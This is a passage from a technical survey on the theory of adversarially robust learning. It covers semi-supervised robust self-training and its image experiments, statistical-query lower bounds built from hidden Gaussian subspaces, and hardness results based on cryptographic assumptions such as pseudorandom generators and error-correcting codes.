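Uesato and colleagues independently proved that one label and order ε²√d unlabelled examples are enough. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use the label differently. Their learner finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is close to the direction of either θ or −θ, and then uses one labelled example to choose between the two. Their theorem requires order d unlabelled examples, far more than √d, but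 this requirement may come only from the proof, which assumes more examples than dimensions.

Self-training also works on the hypercube task, where a few labels are enough to identify the tiny coordinate that reveals the label. The learner still has to see almost every corner, so reaching 99% robust accuracy takes about 263 million examples, as before, but almost none of them need labels.

### Separate requirements for labels and inputs

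Carmon and colleagues asked whether enough unlabelled data would close every gap of this kind. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, studied the question for all distributions and found that the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples needed depend on different properties of the class. The number of labels depends on VC_U, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while keeping each input's label constant across its perturbation set. VC_U is at most the VC dimension d and can be far smaller.

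In a small example, 1,000 widely spaced groups of three points lie on a line. Neighbouring points within a group are 1 apart, and the attacker can move a point by at most 1. Every classifier in the class labels the left point of each group 0 and the right point 1, and the class includes every possible labelling of the middle points. The data are uniform over 1,000 outer points, one from each group, but the learner does not know which of the two was chosen in each.

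The VC dimension is 1,000, because the middle points can take any labels. VC_U is 0, because each outer point has a fixed label and no classifier is robust at a middle point. Ordinary learning needs no data at all. A robust classifier must give each middle point the same label as the outer point that occurs in its group, and the learner has to guess until it has seen that point. If the choice of outer points is random, the average robust error after n examples is

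½ · (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5% at about 2,300 examples, none of which needs a label.

The general algorithm of Attias and colleagues resembles robust self-training:

1. For every classifier in the class, mark the inputs at which an attacker can change its prediction. Count these as errors, whatever the true label.
2. Use the labelled examples to learn a classifier h₁ with standard error at most ε/3. The class with these marks has VC dimension VC_U, so this takes order VC_U/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors.
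3. Label the unlabelled inputs with h₁.
4. Run a supervised robust learner for the agnostic setting on the result.

In the realizable setting, some member of the class has zero robust error on the true labels. The pseudo-labels are wrong on at most ε/3 of inputs, so this member's robust error on the pseudo-labelled data is at most ε/3. The learner in step 4 outputs a classifier whose robust error on that data is at most ε/3 higher. Measuring its error against the true labels instead adds at most ε/3, for a total of at most ε.

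Step 4 determines how many unlabelled inputs are needed. In 2022, the best bound on this number was of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The agnostic bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri reduces it to order d/ε, because the best robust error on the pseudo-labelled data is at most ε/3. Ashtiani and colleagues use their simpler tolerant learner instead, but their bound on the number of unlabelled inputs grows with the number of input dimensions and with 1/ε².

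The 2026 theorems also make the saving in labels smaller. When Attias and colleagues wrote, even a version of their algorithm that used order d/ε labels was an exponential improvement on the known supervised bounds. Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri have since brought the supervised requirement down to the same order, so the remaining saving comes from VC_U being smaller than d. The difference can still be large. For linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, with an ℓ2 attack radius of 0.1, VC_U is about 100 in high dimensions, while d is 3,073 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images.

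Attias and colleagues say that their method reduces the number of labelled examples needed, but not the total number of examples. The known lower bound on the number of examples needed for supervised learning also applies to labelled and unlabelled examples combined.

Unlabelled data help less in the agnostic setting. If the best robust error in the class is η, the algorithm guarantees only that its robust error is at most 3η + ε. The pseudo-labels can be wrong on about a fraction η of the inputs, which raises the best classifier's robust error on them to about 2η, and measuring error against the true labels instead adds another η. For some classes, a learner with only order VC_U labels cannot get much below 1.5η, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Reaching η + ε can take as many labels as the known lower bound for supervised learning. The best CIFAR-10 network of 2024 had a robust error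 of 26%. With that value for η, the guarantee would allow a robust error of 78%, so it does not explain why self-training works on images.

### The image experiments of 2019

For their main experiment, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to the 50,000 labelled training images of CIFAR-10. The added images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by web searches, of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most of the collection falls outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each class and one for everything else. They then kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes, excluding any that were close to a test image.

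At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust self-training reached 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, a leading supervised method with a similar loss. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Certified robust accuracy, which does not depend on the choice of attack, rose from 58.6% to 63.8% at a budget of 2/255. Networks trained with 8,000 labels and the extra images beat networks trained with all 50,000 labels but no extra images, although labels were also used to select those images.

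Removing labels from an existing dataset gives a cleaner test, because researchers can also train on the same images with their true labels. The table shows robust accuracy in five such experiments. The experiments used different networks, budgets and attacks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Labelled only | With unlabelled | With all labels |
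|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Zhai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Zhai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 30.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% |

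In the first three rows, the unlabelled images are worth nearly as much as labelled ones. Zhai and colleagues gained much less from them, probably because of their pseudo-labels. They took these from the current predictions of the network being trained for robustness, rather than from a separate ordinary classifier, and that network classified only about 60% to 73% of unaltered test images correctly. Uesato and colleagues tried both approaches and found the separate classifier clearly better on CIFAR-10 when unlabelled images were plentiful.

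The gain also depends on the attack used to measure it. Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 Tiny Images to CIFAR-10 and compared the result with TRADES on a network of the same depth. Robust accuracy rose from 57.1% to 62.2% under a standard 20-step attack, but only from 52.6% to 53.4% under a stronger one. The network was too small to fit the larger training set robustly, and increasing its depth from 34 to 106 layers raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 56.3%.

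### Wrong pseudo-labels and unsuitable images

Uesato and colleagues varied the error rate of the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy hardly changed between 7% and 23% errors, and even at 48% it was 6.3 points higher than with purely supervised training. Label errors may do more harm on harder tasks. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a rise in pseudo-label errors from 30% to about 50% cut standard accuracy by around 30% and robustness by around 20%. If a classifier learns the wrong label for an input and its prediction is stable, it is wrong on the whole perturbation set around that input.

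The unlabelled inputs must also come from nearly the right distribution. Carmon and colleagues consider a version of the Gaussian model in which only a share α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant and the rest carry no signal. The learner then needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs as it would if all were relevant, and 1/α² times as many inputs in total. If half the data are irrelevant, the total is four times as large. In their image experiments, robust self-training still helped when only half of the added images were relevant.

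When Uesato and colleagues extended their selection from 200,000 to 500,000 Tiny Images, accuracy under the stronger attack fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, below the supervised network's 52.6%. They attribute the drop to the larger share of images unlike those in CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues succeeded with 500,000 images from the same collection, but their selection classifier had an explicit output for unrelated images, whereas Uesato and colleagues ranked images by the confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. *C-Score* (2026), which concerns ordinary semi-supervised learning, warns that such confidence can be misleading when the unlabelled data fall outside the target distribution.

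In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe settings in which unlabelled data from a shifted distribution give better robustness than data from the original one. In the Gaussian model, this could happen if the unlabelled inputs had the same θ but half the noise, because a quarter as many would then be enough.

Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, try to reduce the amount of unlabelled data by favouring inputs near the boundary between classes, which they argue matter most. They group the unlabelled images by their representation in the network's second-to-last layer and favour images almost equally close to two group centres, while keeping some others to avoid overfitting to the boundary. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, this gave nearly the same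 robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the unlabelled images and cut total running time by a factor of three to four. Most of the 500,000 extra images may therefore have been redundant for training, but someone must still collect the whole set before this method can pick out the useful ones.

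## Tasks that are robustly learnable from few examples but not by statistical-query algorithms

The results so far concern how many examples, labeled or unlabeled, are needed to learn a robust classifier. Bubeck and colleagues asked whether finding one can take too much computation even when examples are plentiful. They proved a general theorem about how many examples are enough, and gave a task for which a large family of algorithms, including most standard training methods, cannot efficiently find a robust classifier.

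### Few examples are enough for a finite family

Suppose the learner knows that its task is one of N possible tasks, and that each of them has some classifier with robust error at most δ. The learner lists one such classifier per task and runs RERM on the list. With probability at least 2/3, the result has robust error at most δ + δ′ once the number of examples from each class is of order

(δ + δ′)/δ′² · log N

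The proof is a union bound:

1. Take one classifier from the list, with robust error p. Its robust errors on n independent examples behave like n tosses of a biased coin. By the Chernoff bound, the observed share of errors differs from p by more than a constant times √(p · log N / n) with probability at most 1/(3N).
2. The probability that this happens to at least one of the N classifiers is at most N times as large, or 1/3.
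3. Otherwise, every observed share is accurate. The classifier that suits the true task has an observed share of at most δ + δ′/2, and any classifier with robust error above δ + δ′ has a larger one. RERM therefore never picks such a classifier.

When δ = 0, the calculation is the same as for a hypercube labelling from a known list of candidates. For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 1% robust error, about 69,000 examples per class are enough, and doubling the number of tasks adds 69 examples per class. These numbers don't depend on the dimension or the attacker's budget. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound replaces log N with the VC dimension, which is never worse by more than a constant, but it requires a majority vote, whereas plain RERM is enough for a finite list.

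Most realistic families of tasks are infinite. Bubeck and colleagues cover such a family with a finite set of tasks, so that every task in the family is close to one in the set. Two distributions are close if one can be turned into the other by moving a share δ′ of the probability any distance and the rest by at most ε′. Using the classifier for a nearby task then reduces the attack radius it can withstand by at most ε′ and raises the robust error by at most δ′.

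They apply this to data from generative models, which are neural networks that turn random Gaussian numbers into inputs such as images. If each class is close to the output of some network with W weights of size at most B, in ℓ layers of at most d units, the logarithm of the number of tasks needed is at most of order

W · ℓ · log(dB/δ′)

so the number of examples grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers.

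They offer this as evidence that a shortage of data is not the explanation, but "few" here only means "not exponentially many". For a generator with a million weights of size at most 1, ten layers, d = 3,072 and δ′ = 0.01, the expression comes to about 126 million, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the generator is moderately sized. For Prach and Lampert's hypercube task, which has one version for every labelling of the corners, log N is itself exponential in the dimension, so the theorem does not guarantee learning from few examples.

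The bound can also be loose. The Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues is essentially a family of 2^d tasks, so the theorem gives a bound of order d examples, but the plain average needs only order √d.

### The statistical-query model

Running RERM on a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classifiers is infeasible in practice. Current techniques cannot rule out every faster algorithm without assuming that some other problem is hard. Bubeck and colleagues instead limit how the algorithm can use the data, following the statistical-query model that Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s.

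A statistical-query (SQ) algorithm learns about the data by querying an oracle instead of examining individual examples. It submits a function h that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every input, and for each class the oracle returns a value within τ, the precision, of the average of h over that class. The function can be anything computable from a single input, such as the brightness of one pixel or whether a particular network misclassifies the input. Averaging h over about 1/τ² examples achieves this precision, so a query with τ = 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples.

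Most training methods fit this description. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) lists principal component analysis, k-means clustering, simulated annealing and gradient methods, among others. Gradient descent fits because the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients on each example, which can be estimated with one query per weight. Adversarial training also fits because the attack on each example depends only on that example and the current weights, so the gradient is still an average over examples.

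Even RERM over a finite list of classifiers can be run in the statistical-query (SQ) model, using one query per classifier to estimate its robust error. The model therefore does not restrict what an algorithm can learn given unlimited time. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, stress that their SQ lower bounds concern running time. For the problems they study, simple SQ algorithms need close to the minimum number of examples but take exponential time.

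Methods that exploit exact relations between individual examples are not statistical-query (SQ) algorithms. The standard case is learning a parity, where the label indicates whether an unknown subset of the d input bits contains an odd number of ones. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system after slightly more than d examples. An SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries, because the average of any one function is nearly the same for almost all subsets. Nearest-neighbour classification is not an SQ algorithm either, because it compares a new input with individual training examples.

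Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, can sometimes do more than an SQ algorithm. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that this depends on the batch size b and the rounding error g of the gradients. If b is much larger than log(d)/g², stochastic gradient descent can do no more than an SQ algorithm. If b is below 1/(8g), it can simulate any algorithm that reads individual examples. With a rounding error of 2⁻¹⁰, batches of fewer than 128 examples allow the simulation, while the SQ limit is proven only for batches of well over a million. So the common statement that stochastic gradient descent is an SQ method is not strictly true of ordinary batch sizes. But the simulation needs a network built for the purpose, and it helps only if an efficient algorithm for the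 task exists.

The oracle's errors can be the worst possible for the learner, whereas errors in real averages are random. Feldman and colleagues show that this difference matters little for algorithms that get one yes-or-no answer about each fresh example. An SQ algorithm can simulate n such answers with n queries, each needing precision no finer than about 1/n. If a task needs exponentially many queries even at exponentially fine precision, these algorithms need exponentially many examples.

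### Two classes that differ only in a hidden subspace

The hard task starts with two distributions on a line that share many moments with the standard Gaussian, where the j-th moment is the average of the j-th power. A variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same first three moments as a standard Gaussian. A variable that is 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each has the same first five. Every polynomial of degree 3 or less therefore has the same average under both distributions, even though their closest values, 1 and √3, are about 0.73 apart.

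This extends to any number of moments. Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a classical numerical integration method, gives, for every j, a set of j weighted points that matches the first 2j − 1 moments. Bubeck and colleagues use the sets for two consecutive values of j. For example, the sets of 10 and 11 points match 19 and 21 moments, respectively, and are at least 0.33 apart. In general, the distance is of order 1/√m when both sets match at least m moments.

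They then shrink the points slightly towards zero and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/m. The first m moments still match. The noise is small compared with the distance between the sets, so a value still reveals which distribution it came from, except with a probability exponentially small in m. Call the two blurred distributions A and B. The full task follows in four steps:

1. Choose k perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space at random. They span the hidden subspace.
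2. For an input of class 0, draw its k coordinates along these directions independently from A. For class 1, draw them from B.
3. Fill the other d − k directions with independent standard Gaussian numbers.
4. Add one extra coordinate, equal to 0 for class 0 and to a small number ρ for class 1.

The last step reuses the tiny-feature construction. Logistic regression quickly finds a linear classifier that uses the extra coordinate, but an attacker with a perturbation budget above ρ can erase that coordinate.

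Someone who knows the hidden directions can classify robustly by reading the k hidden values and checking whether most of them lie near the points of A or B. To change the outcome, an attacker must move a large share of these values by about 1/√m each, which takes a total Euclidean change of order √(k/m). The task needs many hidden directions because a single one, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had used, would limit the attack radius to order 1/√m. With the ten-point and eleven-point sets, using 25 hidden directions increases the minimum distance between the classes from 0.33 to about 1.6, before blurring.

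To a learner who does not know the hidden directions, the data look Gaussian in nearly every direction. The learner could search for the hidden directions by computing higher and higher moments until one differs from its Gaussian value. For a single hidden direction, Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) estimate in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* that this search takes roughly d^(m+1) examples and steps, which is 10⁶⁰ for d = 1,000 and m = 19.

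### Why each query rules out few subspaces

The lower bound considers a large collection of N possible subspaces and asks how many of them a single query can detect. Let G be the density of the standard Gaussian in d dimensions and P_U the density of one class when the hidden subspace is U. For any query h,

(average of h under P_U) − (average of h under G) = average under G of [ h · (P_U/G − 1) ]

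The query detects U only if this difference exceeds τ in absolute value. Otherwise, the oracle can answer with the Gaussian average, which reveals nothing about U. The right-hand side is an inner product between h and the function P_U/G − 1, so h can detect U only if it is sufficiently aligned with this function. If the functions for different subspaces are nearly perpendicular, h cannot align with many of them at once.

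The pairwise correlation makes this precise:

χ(U, V) = average under G of [ (P_U/G − 1) · (P_V/G − 1) ]

Suppose that χ(U, U) is at most s for every subspace, and that χ(U, V) is at most c in size for any two different ones. If h detects q subspaces, the sizes of its q inner products add up to more than qτ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because h is never larger than 1, this sum is at most √(qs + q²c). Squaring and rearranging gives

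q ≤ s / (τ² − c)

Each query therefore detects at most this many subspaces through either class, so the learner needs at least on the order of N(τ² − c)/s queries to be likely to detect the right one.

Suppose that N = 10³⁰, s = 10⁶, τ = 10⁻⁶ and c is negligible. A query can detect at most 10¹⁸ subspaces, or one in a trillion, so the learner needs on the order of a trillion queries.

It remains to show that c is tiny, and this is where the matching moments come in. In high dimensions, random subspaces are almost perpendicular. Bubeck and colleagues choose their collection so that a unit vector in one subspace has a shadow of length at most d^(−0.49) in any other. For single hidden directions u and v, the correlation is a sum of powers of the overlap ⟨u, v⟩, and the matching moments cancel every power up to the m-th. The first term that can remain contains the overlap to the power m + 1. With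 d = 1,000 and m = 19, this power is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰. For k-dimensional subspaces the calculation is longer, but a similar cancellation gives

s = m^(O(k)) and c = m^(O(k)) · d^(−Ω(m))

where O(k) stands for at most a constant times k and Ω(m) for at least a constant times m.

If no query detects the subspace, the learner gets the same Gaussian answers for both classes, so it cannot tell them apart. The extra coordinate does not help because it depends only on the label, not on the subspace.

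### The theorem and its quantities

The complete theorem has a parameter γ, which can be any sufficiently small positive number. For every such γ and every sufficiently small ρ, there is a family of tasks with the following properties:

- Almost all inputs have a Euclidean length of order √d or less.
- An ordinary learner can find an accurate linear classifier in polynomial time.
- Some classifier has an exponentially small robust error at an attack radius of order √(1/γ), and order d examples are enough to learn one with 1% robust error at that radius.
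- For any attack radius above ρ, an SQ algorithm needs at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries to reach 1% robust error, even at a precision of 2^(−d^Ω(γ)).

The figure of order d examples follows from the theorem on finite families, because the logarithm of the number of subspaces is at most of order d. Unlike in the hypercube task, the examples here contain the information that a robust learner needs, and the difficulty is extracting it. The SQ learner gets more precise answers than any realistic dataset could supply. A precision of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for instance, corresponds to about 10⁶⁰ examples per query. Bubeck and colleagues add that SQ algorithms cannot achieve even a robust accuracy slightly better than chance.

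The attack radius, √(k/m), is limited because s and c both grow with k. A wider separation needs more hidden directions for each matched moment, but c becomes too large once k exceeds about m · log d / log m. Bubeck and colleagues set m to a small power of d, with an exponent proportional to γ, which gives a radius of order √(1/γ). A smaller γ separates the classes more widely, but the hardness result then holds only for less precise queries.

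In the 2019 version of their paper, Bubeck and colleagues give the largest radius as (log d)^0.49, for inputs of length about √d. Ignoring constants, the radius is 2.8 and the length 55 for d = 3,072, and they are 3.6 and 1,000 for a million dimensions. The classes are therefore far apart compared with ρ but close together compared with the length of the inputs. In the 2018 version, they ask how large the radius would have to be to guarantee an efficient algorithm with nontrivial robustness at radius 1. The 2019 version includes a second task that has a robust classifier at a radius of order √d, and its hardness rests on a cryptographic assumption instead of the SQ model. The SQ theorem also holds for the ℓ∞ distance, after a linear transformation that mixes all the coordinates. The radius stays the same, but individual coordinates can be as large as order √(d · log d).

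The lower bound is "exponential" only in the sense that the number of queries is at least 2^(d^c) for some constant c > 0, which can be very small. With the overlap of d^(−0.49) used in the proof, the logarithm of the number of subspaces grows no faster than about d^0.02. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, 2^(d^0.02) is about 2, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The proof may understate the true difficulty at this size, because allowing more overlap would give many more subspaces.

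As in the hypercube task, the attacker only removes a shortcut: without the extra coordinate, an SQ algorithm cannot learn even an ordinary classifier.

### Algorithms outside the model

An SQ lower bound is strong evidence of hardness only if other kinds of algorithm do no better. Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for every efficient algorithm, though they could not prove it. They expect nearest-neighbour classification to need exponentially many examples, because an input's distances to the two classes have very similar distributions. They wrote in 2018 that the only problems known to be exponentially hard for SQ algorithms but solvable in polynomial time involved linear equations over finite fields, such as parities. Their task uses real numbers, so a fast algorithm for it would be a breakthrough.

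Three years later, Diakonikolas and Kane found an exception that uses real numbers and closely resembles this task. Suppose there is one hidden direction v, and every input has a whole-number coordinate along it, as in the example with values +1 and −1 before blurring. Their algorithm then works roughly as follows:

1. Take d + 1 examples. They have d coordinates each, so some weighted sum of them is zero.
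2. The same weighted sum of their hidden coordinates must also be zero, and these coordinates are whole numbers.
3. Find small whole numbers that satisfy this relation, using the LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points).
4. Solve a system of linear equations for the direction v that produces these numbers.

With 2d examples instead of d + 1, the method tolerates noise of up to about 2^(−cd) in the hidden coordinates, for some constant c > 0. It runs in polynomial time regardless of how many moments match.

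Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, proved that matching moments are enough to make the problem hard for SQ algorithms, with or without blurring. If m moments match, an SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or at least one query with a precision of roughly d^(−m/4). For d = 1,000 and m = 20, this precision is 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to about 10³⁰ examples. The lattice method therefore far outperforms every efficient SQ algorithm on the unblurred version.

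The blurring protects the task of Bubeck and colleagues from this attack. Its noise has a standard deviation of 1/m, where m is a small power of d, while the lattice method needs noise that is exponentially small in d. For 1,000 dimensions, these noise levels are about 0.05 and something like 10⁻³⁰⁰. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) makes the same point about the known SQ lower bounds in general. The lattice method still weakens the argument that SQ hardness for a problem with real numbers implies hardness for all efficient algorithms. The case for this wider hardness now depends more on the noise and on proofs from cryptographic assumptions.

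### Natural distributions and later results

Bubeck and colleagues consider the most important open question to be whether a similar result holds for natural distributions. They note that this is hard even to state, because nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images looks like. Their own task is clearly unnatural, since its classes are designed to match on a huge number of moments and its only easy feature is included so that an adversary can erase it.

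Much of the later work with hidden directions concerns a different kind of robustness, where the training data are corrupted but the test inputs are clean. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) uses hidden directions to prove an SQ lower bound for linear regression with corrupted data, and *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) relies on the same kind of hardness for estimating a Gaussian mean. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) extends the hardness of finding hidden directions to tests that compare a polynomial with a threshold. These results strengthen the case that hidden directions are hard to find, but they do not show that natural data such as photographs contain any.

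*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) gives a result closer to practice, on the speed of gradient descent in a simplified network. Gradient descent eventually reaches the most robust solution, the one with the largest margin between the data and the decision boundary. But after t steps, its margin almost always still falls short of the largest by an amount of order 1/ln t. Halving that gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. If the constant were 1, reaching a gap of 0.05 would take about 500 million steps. In the paper's experiments, convergence was often even slower. Gradient descent is slow here even though a robust solution is not hidden, so the result fits the fourth explanation on Bubeck and colleagues' list, that the right algorithm exists but is not in use.

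Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, and the networks had adversarial examples near most points. Yet a classifier that measures an input's distance from the centre is robust and easy to compute. The failure of standard networks on a task is therefore weak evidence that the task is computationally hard.

For at least one standard problem, robust learning takes no more computation than ordinary learning. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, consider d-dimensional inputs from a Gaussian or a similarly well-behaved distribution, with labels that a flat boundary fits only approximately. Their algorithm learns a classifier whose standard error is within order ε of the best halfspace's, and an attacker with radius r can change the classifier's prediction on only about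 a fraction r of inputs. The algorithm takes about d^(1/ε²) examples and steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches both the best known algorithm for ordinary learning and a known SQ lower bound for it.

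## Hardness of robust learning from cryptographic assumptions

Unlike the statistical-query lower bound, a lower bound based on a cryptographic assumption applies to every efficient algorithm, meaning every algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The result is conditional, because it proves only that an efficient algorithm that learns the task robustly could be used to break a cryptographic system, and nobody has proved that such systems are unbreakable.

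### A pseudorandom string with a label attached

A pseudorandom generator G stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one noticeably better than by guessing. Suppose seeds have 500 bits and outputs have 1,000. In a toy task, each input is a label bit followed by 1,000 other bits. Those 1,000 bits are truly random for class 0, and for class 1 they are G(s) for a random seed s.

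An ordinary learner only has to read the label bit, but an attacker can set that bit to 0. An efficient robust learner would then give anyone a way to break the generator:

1. Take a string z that is either random or an output of G.
2. Generate a training set, which is easy because G is public and seeds are random.
3. Run the learner on it to get a classifier f.
4. Put a 0 in front of z and read off f's answer.

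If f has 51% robust accuracy, it is right at least 51% of the time against this attacker, so it recognises outputs of G better than chance. That contradicts the assumption about G, so no efficient learner achieves even 51% once the strings are long enough.

A robust classifier exists. There are only 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so nearly all random strings are far from every output. One robust classifier answers 1 if the string is within 50 bit flips of some output, and 0 otherwise. An attacker with 50 flips cannot fool it on class 1, and can fool it on class 0 only if the random string lies within 100 flips of an output. The chance of that is below one in two billion. But this classifier has to search through 2⁵⁰⁰ seeds, and by the assumption no efficient classifier can replace it.

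In the toy task, a robust classifier exists but nobody can run it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn left this case out of their list of four explanations. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues added it in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), then looked for a task with a robust classifier that is fast to run but hard to learn.

### A generator with a trapdoor

The solution was a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its outputs easy to recognise. The construction uses the Blum–Blum–Shub generator from the 1980s, which works with a number N = pq, where p and q are large primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

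1. Turn the seed into a number x₀ that is a square modulo N.
2. Find the square roots of x₀ modulo N. There are four, and exactly one of them is itself a square. Call it x₁.
3. Repeat this to get x₂, x₃ and so on.
4. Output 1 for every odd number in the sequence x₁, x₂, … and 0 for every even one.

For example, let N = 7 × 11 = 77 and x₀ = 4. The four square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75, of which only 9 is itself a square modulo 77. The next numbers are 25, 16 and 4, so the output starts with 1, 1, 0, 0.

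Anyone who knows p and q can find the roots modulo each prime and combine them. The generator's security against people who don't know the factors rests on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares that pass the same simple tests. Under this assumption, the output looks random to them even if they see the seed.

In the learning task, inputs of class 1 consist of a seed followed by the generator's output, and inputs of class 0 are random strings of the same length. An extra coordinate reveals the label, but it can be arbitrarily small, so no efficient learner does noticeably better than chance even against a very weak attacker. A learner with unlimited time needs few examples, because the number required grows only linearly with the key's length in bits.

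### Which classifier is efficient, and at what perturbation size

Bubeck and colleagues say the task has a classifier that is both efficiently computable and maximally robust, meaning it withstands changes comparable to the size of the inputs themselves. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) object in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that the known efficient classifier withstands only a constant number of flipped bits.

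Some of the difference comes from the units. Bubeck and colleagues measure Euclidean length, and flipping k bits is a change of length √k. A Euclidean budget of order √n therefore lets the attacker flip a constant share of n bits. But the two accounts still disagree after conversion, because the original argument combines facts about two different classifiers:

- One classifier searches all seeds, as in the toy task. It withstands flips in a constant share of the bits but takes exponential time.
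- The other knows p and q. It reads the seed from the input, computes the generator's output and compares it with the rest of the string. This takes polynomial time, but the theorem behind it covers only unaltered inputs.

Flipping one bit of the seed gives a different x₀ and an unrelated output, so the comparison fails. The classifier can try every possible set of flips, which takes polynomial time when the number of flips is fixed. For a seed of 2,048 bits, there are 2,048 ways to flip one bit, about 2.1 million ways to flip two and about 3.5 × 10²⁶ ways to flip ten.

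The efficient classifier known for this task therefore withstands any constant number of flipped bits, or a perturbation of constant Euclidean length. Whether an efficient classifier can withstand a number of flipped bits that grows with n is an open problem in number theory. The abstract of the 2019 paper by Bubeck and colleagues makes only the weaker claim that their tasks are "information theoretically" easy to learn robustly for large perturbations. The search over all seeds supports this claim.

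### Error-correcting codes make the hidden rule robust

Degwekar and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code can repair the construction. Such a code encodes a message as a longer codeword, so that a decoder can recover the message even after an attacker flips some of the bits. There are efficient codes that can correct any m/8 flips in an m-bit codeword, with codewords only a constant factor longer than the message. If the input contains the encoded seed, the classifier can decode it and then compare the strings as before.

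With codes, the hardness can also come from a much weaker assumption, the existence of one-way functions. Any one-way function is enough to build a pseudorandom function family F_k. Each secret key k selects a function that assigns a bit to every string x, and without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a completely random labelling. In the task of Degwekar and colleagues, an input with label b is

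( b, Encode( x, F_k(x) ⊕ b ) )

where x is random and F_k(x) ⊕ b equals F_k(x) for class 0 and the opposite bit for class 1. An ordinary learner reads b. A classifier that knows k decodes the message, computes F_k(x) and compares it with the last bit. The learner can decode too, because the code is public, but once the attacker has set b to 0 it would have to predict F_k on a string it has never seen.

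With 1,000-bit codewords, the classifier with the key withstands 125 flips, while a single flip reduces every efficiently learned classifier to chance. Without the error-correcting code, the attacker could also fool the classifier with the key by flipping the last bit of the message.

This is the hypercube task with labels determined by a short key instead of chosen arbitrarily, so a learner no longer has to see nearly every corner. About 135 examples are enough to identify a 128-bit key, because a wrong key agrees with each label only about half the time. The difficulty is now computation rather than data, since finding the key means searching through some 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates.

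If F_k is replaced by a function g that no efficient program can compute better than chance, no efficient robust classifier exists, although an inefficient one does. Nakkiran had used the same hard labelling, but without a code to protect it. A random g is hard enough, so the result needs no unproven assumption, but whoever generates the examples has to compute g. A one-way permutation f, a one-way function that rearranges the strings of a given length, avoids this problem. The message becomes f(x) together with a bit of information about x that is hard to predict from f(x). Whoever generates the data starts from x and can compute both parts efficiently, while the classifier sees f(x) and would have to invert f to find the bit.

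### Noisy parities

In the tasks described so far, the hard rule is as hard for an ordinary learner as for a robust one, and ordinary learning is easy only because of the label bit. Degwekar and colleagues also built a task that needs no label bit, using the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. Gaussian elimination easily solves a system of parity equations, but no efficient method is known for solving one in which a small random share of the equations is wrong.

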